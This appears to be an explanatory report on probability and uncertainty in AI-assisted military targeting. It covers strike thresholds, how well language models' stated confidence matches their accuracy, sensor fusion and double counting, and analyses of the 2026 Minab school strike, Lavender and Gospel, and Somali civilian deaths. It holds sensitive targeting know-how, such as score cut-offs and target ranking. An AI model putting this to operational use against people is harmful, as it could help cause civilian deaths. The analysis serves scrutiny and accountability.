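If the commander judges a wrong strike to be 19 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for striking is 19 ÷ (19 + 1), or 95%. The 82% alert is below that. If a wasted drone flight is a nineteenth as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold for sending a drone to take a closer look is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%, so even the 15% alert justifies the flight.

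The *p* in the formula is the real probability, which may differ from the score on the screen. If scores of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, a commander who strikes at 0.95 will make one wrong strike in five instead of the intended one in twenty.

The calculation turns a commander's judgement of how bad each error would be into a threshold for striking, but it can't settle whether a strike is lawful or ethical. It puts civilian deaths and military losses on one scale, though there is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. A commander who judged missing a launcher to be nine times as bad as a wrong strike would get a threshold of 10%, and would then bomb buildings that were probably homes. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible steps to verify that a target is military, however valuable it might be.

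The formula also doesn't account for the kind of evidence behind a probability. Suppose 95% of the men in a camp are fighters. The probability for any man there would reach the threshold, even if nobody knew anything about him in particular. Many people would think it wrong to kill him because of a statistic about the camp. The formula also compares only two options, though the best choice may be to wait or look again.

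Sometimes there is little time to do either. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) recounts how the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes detected an approaching aircraft on 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats. Officers reported that it was descending towards the ship, but its transponder indicated a commercial flight. The crew took it for an Iranian fighter and fired two missiles. It was an airliner, and all 290 people on board were killed. Shooting down an airliner or failing to stop an attack could each have killed many people. Given a high estimate of the chance of attack, the formula would therefore have favoured firing under most judgements of how bad each mistake would be, and it could not have corrected that estimate.

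### Confidence in language models

There are two common ways to get a confidence figure from a large language model. Software can read the probability the model assigned to the word or letter of its answer, or a user can ask the model how sure it is. The model generates its reply to that question as text, just as it generated the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it.

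Studies disagree about how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and reported that their confidence was well calibrated. When models reported very little uncertainty, more than 90% of their answers were right. However, the exams are public, so the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

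*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 were overconfident on average, stating 88% confidence but answering correctly 79% of the time. The gap depended heavily on difficulty. In one test, the models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live, then estimated the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. For one year, they estimated 34% on average, when the real figure, calculated from American life tables, was about 10%. For 20 years, they estimated 81%, when the real figure was 92%.

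Overconfidence was much worse on a much harder test. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling open conjectures in geometry. Across the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time.

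The model settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore have used the estimates to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model would settle.

The model also chose the conjectures itself, picking ones it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Choosing this way tends to favor cases where the estimate is too high, which may explain part of the gap. Planning software that shows a commander only its highest-rated plans could have the same problem.

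These results conflict less than they seem to, because the questions differed in difficulty. Accuracy averaged 81% on the Brazilian exams and 10% on the conjectures, and models appear to lower their confidence too little as questions get harder. None of the three studies used military intelligence. A staff usually can't tell in advance how hard an intelligence question is for a model, so a good record on routine summaries is weak evidence of how reliable the model's forecasts are.

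Models also differ in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that only a person who had been in a particular place could answer. The two best models each had a Brier score of 0.103, and the worst had 0.367. Five did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four answers and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst was among Google's newest models in the test, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated. One human volunteer scored 0.105, but a single person is a weak basis for comparing models with people.

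Part of the overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after this training. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average, while expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1 points. The chat versions were also more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer in a user's message, by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the confidence measure. To reduce this effect, an officer could paste the model's answer into a new message before asking how likely it is to be right.

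Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found that extra training can improve calibration. When they trained small models on labelled answers, the ECE of the largest fell from 16.8 to 6.0 points on a test of common sense. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for reaching the right answer after writing out its reasoning, made it more accurate but left its ECE at 14.8 points. Yet Michael and colleagues found that models built to reason were better calibrated in the lifespan test.

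Differences in method probably explain much of this disagreement. Yaldiz and colleagues trained the better-calibrated models to give only a label. They measured the probability of the final answer letter, which is close to 1 once the written reasoning has reached that answer. Michael and colleagues asked for a stated percentage instead.

A vendor's claim that a model is "calibrated" means little unless the vendor specifies the type of score and the kind of question. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the developers' reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. An armed force that wants this information will usually have to measure calibration itself.

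### Ensembles and conformal prediction

Training several models for the same task, each from a different starting point or on a different sample of the data, can give a better warning. Such a group is called an ensemble. Suppose five models each score two pictures for "tank". They all give the first picture about 0.5, but they give the second 0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. Both averages are about 0.5. The similar scores for the first picture suggest that it is ambiguous, while the wide spread for the second suggests that it is unlike the training data.

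Lack of knowledge and ordinary ambiguity call for different remedies. In *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020) imagine a classifier of enemy vehicles that encounters a new camouflage pattern. They argue that it should report its lack of knowledge separately from ambiguity, so that an analyst knows not to trust the label. An ensemble can report this lack of knowledge only if its members disagree. If all five learned from the same pictures that one pattern means "tank", they may make the same mistake.

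Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels that includes the correct one at a guaranteed rate. For a rate of 90%, engineers might take 99 labelled images that the model did not train on and note the score the model gave the correct label for each. They rank the 99 scores from highest to lowest and find the 90th, which might be 0.3. For each new image, the software then lists every label that scores at least 0.3. A clear image might produce "tank" alone, while a blurred one might produce "tank or self-propelled gun".

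The guarantee depends on the new image coming from the same conditions as the other 99. If it does, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being in the top 90, which puts the correct label on the list. The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

The 90% is an average over all images, so it can hide a complete failure on rare targets. If 1% of vehicles are launchers, a system could list the correct label for 91% of the other vehicles and for none of the launchers, and still reach 90% overall. Engineers can set a separate cutoff for launchers, but only if they have enough labelled pictures of them.

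Distribution shift weakens the guarantee because the new images no longer come from the same conditions as the 99. If snow lowers the scores so much that only 60% of correct labels reach 0.3, the lists will contain the correct label 60% of the time, but the software will still display them as 90% sets. An enemy can cause such a shift deliberately by choosing new camouflage that lowers the scores. Ensembles can also fail in new conditions, because their members may still agree about an unfamiliar object.

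Tomsett and colleagues expect such conditions to be normal in coalition operations, where data changes quickly and there is little time to label it. Resetting the cutoff takes far fewer labelled pictures than retraining a detector, perhaps a hundred instead of thousands, but the new cutoff is useful only while conditions stay the same.

### How people misread probabilities

War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* describes a hypothetical soldier whose small drone finds three men a kilometre ahead. His tablet shows a 59% chance that they are hostile and offers three choices: investigate, pass the track to another aircraft, or arrange a strike. One soldier might treat 59% as a coin toss, and another might treat it as a "yes". If the figure is calibrated, 41 of every 100 such groups are not hostile. By the threshold formula, a strike makes sense only if killing three harmless men is less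 than about 1.4 times (0.59 ÷ 0.41) as bad as letting three enemies go.

People also mistakenly call a forecast wrong because the less likely event happened. The article's example is the 2016 American presidential election, in which forecasts gave Hillary Clinton about a 70% chance and Donald Trump won. An event with a 30% chance should happen in three cases out of ten, so one such result is poor evidence against the forecast. If everything a forecaster rated at 70% came true, the forecaster would be underconfident. A commander who abandons a system after one surprise, or trusts it after one success, is also judging it by a single result. A better test is to record many forecasts and score them together.

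One officer may take the word "likely" to mean 55% and another 80%. Dreslin and Baweja cite a 2025 experiment by Dhami and colleagues that compared verbal and visual ways of showing probability to intelligence analysts. The analysts were slightly more sensitive to the words but interpreted every format inconsistently. Printing a number beside the word would at least give every officer the same figure to start from.

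Officials' own judgements of probability are often poor. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), by the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by national security officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), statements they considered 90% likely were true only about 60% of the time. Their errors tended to be false positives, so an official who adjusts a model's figure by instinct may well make it less accurate. Two minutes of training improved their performance significantly, so trying such training with users of decision-support software would take little time.

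The wording of a forecast can also help. Probasco and colleagues compare "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of the cases where certain indicators appeared. They prefer the second because it gives a commander a better understanding of the risk. It also prompts the commander to ask how many cases there were and whether they resemble the present one. If unrest followed in nine out of ten cases, a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 60% to 98% for the underlying rate. With 900 out of 1,000 cases, the range would be 88% to 92%.

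Even if the indicators appeared before 90% of uprisings, unrest may have followed far fewer than 90% of their appearances. The launcher detector, for example, gave an alert for 90% of launchers, but only 15% of its alerts were right.

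## Combining many sources into one picture

An alert that is right only 15% of the time becomes much more useful if a different sensor supports it. Fusion software can build a strong case by combining weak evidence in this way, but it overstates the strength of the case if it counts the same evidence twice.

### Matching and weighting reports

The software first has to work out which reports describe the same object. Suppose a drone places a vehicle 1,000 metres along a road, with a typical error of 50 metres, and a ground radar places one at 1,100 metres, with a typical error of 100 metres. If the errors are independent, two reports of the same vehicle would typically differ by √(50² + 100²), or about 112 metres. These differ by 100 metres, so they could easily describe one vehicle. If they differed by 500 metres, the software would probably put two vehicles on the map.

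Two vehicles parked 100 metres apart could produce the same pair of reports as a single vehicle, so the software also compares details such as size, heading and radio signals. When there are many vehicles, it looks for the set of pairings between reports with the least total mismatch, and some systems keep several possible sets until more reports arrive. The map will show too few vehicles if the software merges reports of different vehicles, and too many if it fails to merge reports of the same one.

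Delays make matching harder. In the earlier example of a gun in a wood, a receiver had picked up an artillery radio two kilometres away an hour earlier. A gun moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers that distance in four minutes, so the positions barely help to decide whether the radio belonged to the gun.

After matching two reports, the software averages their positions and gives the more precise report more weight. A common rule makes each weight proportional to 1 ÷ error². The drone's error is half the radar's, so its report gets four times the weight:

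combined position = 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 1,100 = 1,020 metres

typical error = 1 ÷ √(1/50² + 1/100²) ≈ 45 metres

The result is slightly more precise than the drone's report alone. The software then predicts where the vehicle is heading, increases the estimated error as time passes, and repeats the averaging when another report arrives. All of this depends on the stated errors being accurate. If jamming has put the drone's navigation 300 metres off, the software will still give the drone's report more weight unless it detects the jamming.

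### Counting evidence twice

Whether the vehicle is a missile launcher is a yes-or-no question, and Bayes' rule gives the way to update the answer:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the vehicle is a launcher, divided by the chance of seeing it if the vehicle is something else. The launcher detector flags 90% of launchers and 5% of other vehicles, so an alert has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, the odds start at 1 to 99. One alert multiplies those odds by 18, giving 18 to 99, which is a probability of 18 ÷ 117, or about 15%.

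Two mediocre sensors can together provide quite good evidence. If an infrared sensor with the same success and false-alarm rates also flags the vehicle, and the two sensors make their mistakes independently, the odds become 18 × 18 = 324 to 99, or a probability of about 77%.

But suppose the second alert is a copy of the first. The drone's unit sent its alert to an allied headquarters, which passed it on under a new reference number. The copy would arrive whether or not the vehicle was a launcher, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the real chance stays at 15%. Software that treats the copy as new evidence will show 77%. A second copy will raise that to 98%, above the 95% strike threshold in the earlier example, although nobody has looked at the vehicle again.

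Sources can also be partly independent. Suppose engineers trained two detectors on the same pictures, so both tend to mistake fuel tankers for launchers. Among vehicles the first has flagged, the second flags 90% of the launchers and 50% of the others. The second detector's alert has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and raises the chance that the vehicle is a launcher only to 25%.

| Evidence | Real chance | Shown if the software assumes independence |
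|---|---|---|
| One alert | 15% | 15% |
| Two independent alerts | 77% | 77% |
| Two alerts from detectors with similar weaknesses | 25% | 77% |
| One alert and a copy of it | 15% | 77% |
| One alert and two copies | 15% | 98% |

### Tracing where a report came from

To avoid double counting, a system can label each report with its provenance, meaning the original sensor, the time of the observation and everyone who has processed it since. If two reports come from the same observation, the software can drop one. If two headquarters have each combined several reports, the software can compare the provenance of those reports and remove the overlap before merging the two estimates.

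Records of where a report came from are easily lost. An ally may remove a report's origin to protect an agent. An analyst may enter a drone's alert in a daily summary as "possible launcher near the depot", which then looks like a separate human source. A language model that summarises both the alert and the daily summary may describe "multiple reports" of a launcher, although both come from the same drone.

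Even complete records can't show every shared cause of error. If a camera and a radar both detect the same decoy, their records are separate all the way back to the sensors. The same is true of the detectors that confuse tankers with launchers, unless the records also list their training data.

When the software can't determine whether two alerts are independent, it can count only one or show the whole range from 15% to 77%. Counting only one discards evidence if the second alert came from a separate observation. The range is less convenient to read, but it gives staff a reason to find out where the second alert came from.

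A large platform can receive the same observation twice through many routes. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson puts the number at more than 179. Neither count measures how many independent observations support a given symbol on the map.

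### Old, missing and conflicting data

A correct report can become wrong before anyone uses it. If 5% of military buildings changed use each year, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of the original labels would still be right after ten years. A mobile launcher's reported position may be useless after half an hour. Software can lower its confidence as a record ages, but only if the record includes the date someone last checked the object. The date of the last edit may be much later, because a clerk can correct a spelling mistake without inspecting the building.

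A blank area on the map is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the detector flagged nothing there or that no sensor covered it. In the district where a fifth of the vehicles are launchers, a vehicle that the detector has examined and not flagged has a 2.6% chance of being a launcher, while a vehicle on a road that no sensor has covered still has a 20% chance.

Records may also contradict each other, with one listing a building as a barracks and another as a clinic. Software can be set to prefer the newer record or the one from the more authoritative database, but the newer record may repeat an old label under a new date, and the authoritative database may be slow to change. Displaying both labels takes up space, but it shows an officer that the building's use needs checking.

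A map that shows one symbol per object, without dates, sources or disagreements, can make a building someone checked yesterday look the same as one that nobody has checked for a decade. Designers have good reason to leave these details out, because they make the map harder to read. Manson describes an artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, and who could see little of why the software had flagged them.

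### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood beside a base of the naval branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and its building had once been part of that base.

Satellite images show when this changed. The New York Times (2026) found that the building was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers had disappeared, three public entrances had opened, a sports field had been painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the wall to 2015 and a play area visible on Google Earth to as early as 2017. Online maps labelled the building a school, and it had its own website, according to Associated Press reporting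 quoted in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026).

The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) reports that the group identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths (168 children and 14 teachers), according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

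Early counts varied too. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died, according to Stewart and Ali's Reuters report, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), an NPR report, put the number of civilians killed at 165 or more, and Iranian officials gave the New York Times a figure of at least 175. An Iranian-American journalist interviewed in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) doubted such figures because they all came from the Iranian government. The names Airwars later collected remove much of that doubt for the lower totals, but they don't confirm the figure of 182.

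There is also strong public evidence that the United States fired. A video that the New York Times verified shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and only the United States used Tomahawks in this war. The US government hasn't formally accepted responsibility, and President Trump at first blamed Iran.

### How the school stayed on the target list

Nearly everything known about the cause comes from officials who spoke anonymously. Many outlets carry their accounts, so it is easy to count the same account twice. The Los Angeles Times article, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* all describe the findings of one Bloomberg investigation.

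The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible enemy locations. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. One person told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the war.

According to the New York Times' sources, the DIA's data still labelled the building a military target when the data reached Centcom, and officers there used it to create the coordinates for the strike. Accounts of the label differ. A source told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory, while Bloomberg's sources described a Revolutionary Guard facility.

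Bloomberg's sources said that at least one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database used for targeting. A CNN report, which The New Arab summarised in July, similarly said that a separate surveillance tool picked up the changes but that they never reached the database. The two reports may concern the same record.

That record could have greatly changed the estimate. Suppose planners were 95% sure the building was military, or odds of 19 to 1. If a painted playground and separate public entrances are 100 times as likely at a school as at a military building, the odds would fall to 19 to 100, a probability of about 16%. These numbers are invented, but almost any reasonable ones would have justified another look. The record could be included in a calculation only if a person or software connected it to the right building.

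Officers are expected to check older DIA data against newer satellite images, and three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform included warnings to do so. The sources said officials bypassed repeated warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Time was short because the administration wanted an overwhelming first day, with more than 1,000 targets hit in 24 hours.

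Reviews by teams that work to prevent civilian harm had become routine, but officials told Bloomberg that nobody from such a team reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's staff for this work, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

### The investigation

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. By 11 March, a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, according to the New York Times. Amnesty International USA (2026) notes that a White House spokesperson said on 10 March that the Pentagon would release a full report. Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Centcom.

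According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent, that general submitted an initial report in April, and Centcom has held it since. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported further pressure from Congress. In September, a UN fact-finding mission made a nonbinding finding that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target.

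Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. In October, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report of plans to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, although a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the annual defence bill as still unsettled on 17 November. That month, The Atlantic, as relayed in Arabic by Lebanon 24's *تقرير أميركي* ("American report"), noted that Centcom's report remained unpublished. No public release was known as of December 2026.

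### Whether AI was to blame

Those who blame AI point out that much of the work went through Maven. The Washington Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the Iran campaign, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Bloomberg's sources said that the Minab site went into Maven with its old classification and came out as a recommended target for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff spent hours preparing such lists, but much of that work now took minutes. The software may therefore have made the old classification seem more credible and left less time for anyone to question it.

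Some Centcom staff also expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials said, though it isn't clear why. The published accounts don't establish whether the warnings CNN reported appeared in Maven or in a different program. If they appeared in Maven, the expectation was reasonable and the failure was ignoring the warnings. Otherwise, staff who looked only at Maven may never have seen them.

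In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), legal researcher Marta Bo says such platforms can flag old data and prompt users to get newer images. She argues that planners who used one without setting up those checks would be failing to take precautions. Matt Howard, of an anti-war veterans' group, goes further in Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*, calling Palantir and its targeting systems "equally as responsible" as the people who made the decision.

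The opposing argument is that the false label came from the database and would have been there without Maven. Officials told the New York Times in March that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on a target list, since the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

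Something similar happened in 1999, long before Maven, when the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin".

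The database explanation is the stronger one for how the error began, but it is weaker on why nobody caught it. The officials who played down new technology in March spoke less than two weeks after the strike. In September, officials who described a nearly finished investigation included over-reliance on AI among the causes. People can rely too much on software that works as intended, so this finding doesn't show that Maven malfunctioned.

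No public evidence shows that a detection model misidentified the school. It is also not known whether Claude, the Anthropic language model used with Maven in the campaign, processed anything about the site. Nor is it known who approved the target, whether Maven displayed the age of its label, or whether planners would have found the mistake if they had had several more days.

Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. Such a feature could check an old label against newer satellite images, but it couldn't have found the analyst's 2019 note unless someone had first connected Maven to the system that held it.

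## Ranking and nominating targets

Once reports appear as symbols on a map, someone has to choose which to examine first. Target nomination means proposing a person, object or place as a target before anyone approves an attack. Nomination software scores and ranks the candidates, then shows an officer the top of the list.

### Scores and cut-offs

A ranking usually has to combine the probability that a candidate target is correctly labeled with its military value, or how much its loss would hurt the enemy. A simple method multiplies the two. In this invented list, military value runs from 0 to 100.

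| Candidate | Chance that the label is right | Military value | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected headquarters | 0.35 | 90 | 31.5 |
| Missile launcher | 0.80 | 35 | 28.0 |
| Radar | 0.95 | 25 | 23.8 |
| Supply truck | 0.90 | 5 | 4.5 |

The suspected headquarters ranks first, even though it is probably something else, because its high value outweighs the weak evidence. This order is useful for deciding where to send the next drone but bad for choosing missile targets. A force can avoid this problem by ranking only targets that meet a minimum probability. A minimum of 90% would leave only the radar and the truck.

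Officers can have Maven list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). After an attack, the system can go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Public accounts don't explain how it calculates importance, or whether weak evidence lowers a target's rank. Maven's map also marks no-strike sites in blue (*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*), but this protects only places someone has entered as no-strike sites.

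Scoring people is harder, because a camera can show a gun barrel but not whether someone belongs to an armed group. Engineers can start with people whom intelligence officers have already identified as members and train a model to find what they have in common, which might include the numbers they call, the chat groups they belong to, and how often they move house. The model then scores everyone else by how closely they resemble those members. A fighter's brother or a local policeman may score highly because he resembles a fighter in all three ways.

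Suppose such a model scores 100,000 men, of whom 5,000 are fighters.

| Cut-off | Names listed | Fighters | Wrong listings | Share of list wrong | Share wrong among names just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 80 | 2,500 | 2,150 | 350 | 14% | 20% |
| 70 | 5,000 | 3,400 | 1,600 | 32% | 50% |
| 60 | 10,000 | 4,300 | 5,700 | 57% | 82% |

Lowering the cut-off from 90 to 60 makes the list ten times as long and produces 114 times as many wrong listings. The newest names are also wrong more often than the list as a whole. At a cut-off of 70, about a third of the list is wrong, compared with half of the names added when the cut-off was last lowered.

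Any test result therefore applies to only one cut-off. Testers who checked a sample from the 1,000-name list would report 95% accuracy, which would be badly misleading for the 5,000-name list.

Demand for targets can lower the cut-off score without anyone deciding to accept more mistakes. If a headquarters wants 100 new names a day and has already nominated everyone who scores above 90, its staff must either find new intelligence or take names with lower scores.

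### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's air force ran out of targets in Gaza in the wars of 2014 and 2021. The Israeli military set up a targeting division in 2019 to find more. The division uses Gospel, software that searches surveillance data and recommends targets, mostly buildings, to an analyst. Another system, Lavender, lists people as possible targets.

Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers. They spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, which published their accounts in April 2024 and shared them with The Guardian. The officers said Lavender at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved its wide use after a check found 90% of a sample of its listings correct.

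If that 10% error rate held for the whole list of 37,000 men, 3,700 were on it wrongly. According to +972, the sample contained several hundred names. If it contained 300, chance alone would typically shift the measured error rate by 1.7 percentage points, which gives a range of roughly 3,100 to 4,300 men.

A bigger doubt is whether the sample and the 37,000 names came from the same cut-off. One officer told +972 that the number of names kept changing because it depended on where the military set the cut-off for a Hamas operative. A looser cut-off, he said, brought in police and civil defence workers. If the 37,000 names came from a looser cut-off than the sample, the number of wrong listings was probably higher than 3,700.

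An "error" here was a listed man who turned out not to be affiliated with the armed group. The checkers presumably could compare each listing only with other intelligence, so they would have missed any mistake that appeared in both. The 10% also excludes people killed alongside a correctly listed man. Officers said the military preferred to attack junior members at home and typically used unguided bombs, which destroyed the whole house. The 90% is a precision figure, so it doesn't measure how many fighters the list missed.

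One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each name, handled dozens a day, and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. According to +972, the usual check was whether the target was a man. That would catch a woman the software had listed by mistake, but not any of the 3,700 men. Another officer defended the practice, arguing that in wartime a junior militant wasn't worth the hours a full check would take.

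The Israeli military denies using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It describes the "system" as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Those directives may well exist, but they don't show how long officers spent on each name after October 2023. No outsider has published an inspection of the list or the sample, so the figures of 37,000 and 10% still depend on the officers' word.

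Most of the evidence about Gospel concerns how many targets it produces. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the targeting division once found 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that with the software it produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021, and half of those were attacked. That would be about 550 attacks over the 11 days of the war, but another account credits Gospel with only about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck. Kohavi may have been counting all the targets produced by the division's hundreds of soldiers, not just Gospel's. Even if both sources are honest, neither total shows how many of the buildings were correctly identified.

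In its report on that war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a US think tank, identified a flaw in Gospel's training data. The data covered targets but not non-targets, because analysts had thrown away the intelligence on places they had examined and rejected. Those places would have been the best examples of harmless buildings that look suspicious. Without them, engineers can't easily teach a model to leave such buildings off the list, and testers can't count how often it wrongly includes them.

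### What the Iran figures count

The numbers from the 2026 war against Iran are larger and measure several different things. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that Maven generated "hundreds" of strike coordinates in the same period. If both figures are right, some of the targets' coordinates probably came from elsewhere, such as plans staff prepared before the war.

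According to Katrina Manson's figures, which GZERO Media reports, the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. These figures describe capacity, and "process" might cover anything from retrieving a record to drafting a plan of attack. They don't mean that officers approved 5,000 targets a day or that aircraft struck that many. The similarity between the old capacity and the 1,000 strikes on the first day is a coincidence.

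According to Klare, the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites and 1,500 air-defence sites. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a fifteenth of the 5,000 a day that the system could supposedly process. The White House called them all legitimate military targets, but journalists reported visible destruction of civilian facilities.

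Foreign Policy In Focus says that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. Support could mean that the software found the target, or only that an officer looked at the target on Maven's map.

In remarks included in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months. In the war with Iran, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes for each target. That could be enough time to assemble records that other people had recently checked, but the Minab school's record had been out of date for years.

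### Civilian deaths in Somalia

None of these figures measures harm to civilians. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) is a rare attempt to connect Maven with civilian deaths. The Intercept published it in November with Airwars, the group that identified victims of the Minab strike. The article uses Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived there, in December 2017, with the two years after. The figures below come from a summary of the article, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except those in the last row, which are deaths divided by strikes.

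| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths reflect a higher toll per strike.

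Even that higher toll could be partly due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With so few cases, chance typically shifts the difference between two such shares by about 5 percentage points, and the difference here is 6 points or slightly more. Deaths per strike vary even more, because a single bomb on a crowded house can change the total.

The United States also changed its rules for strikes. In 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard. It also moved approval from the White House to lower levels of command, according to *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026). Looser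 rules would likely produce more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike, with or without new software.

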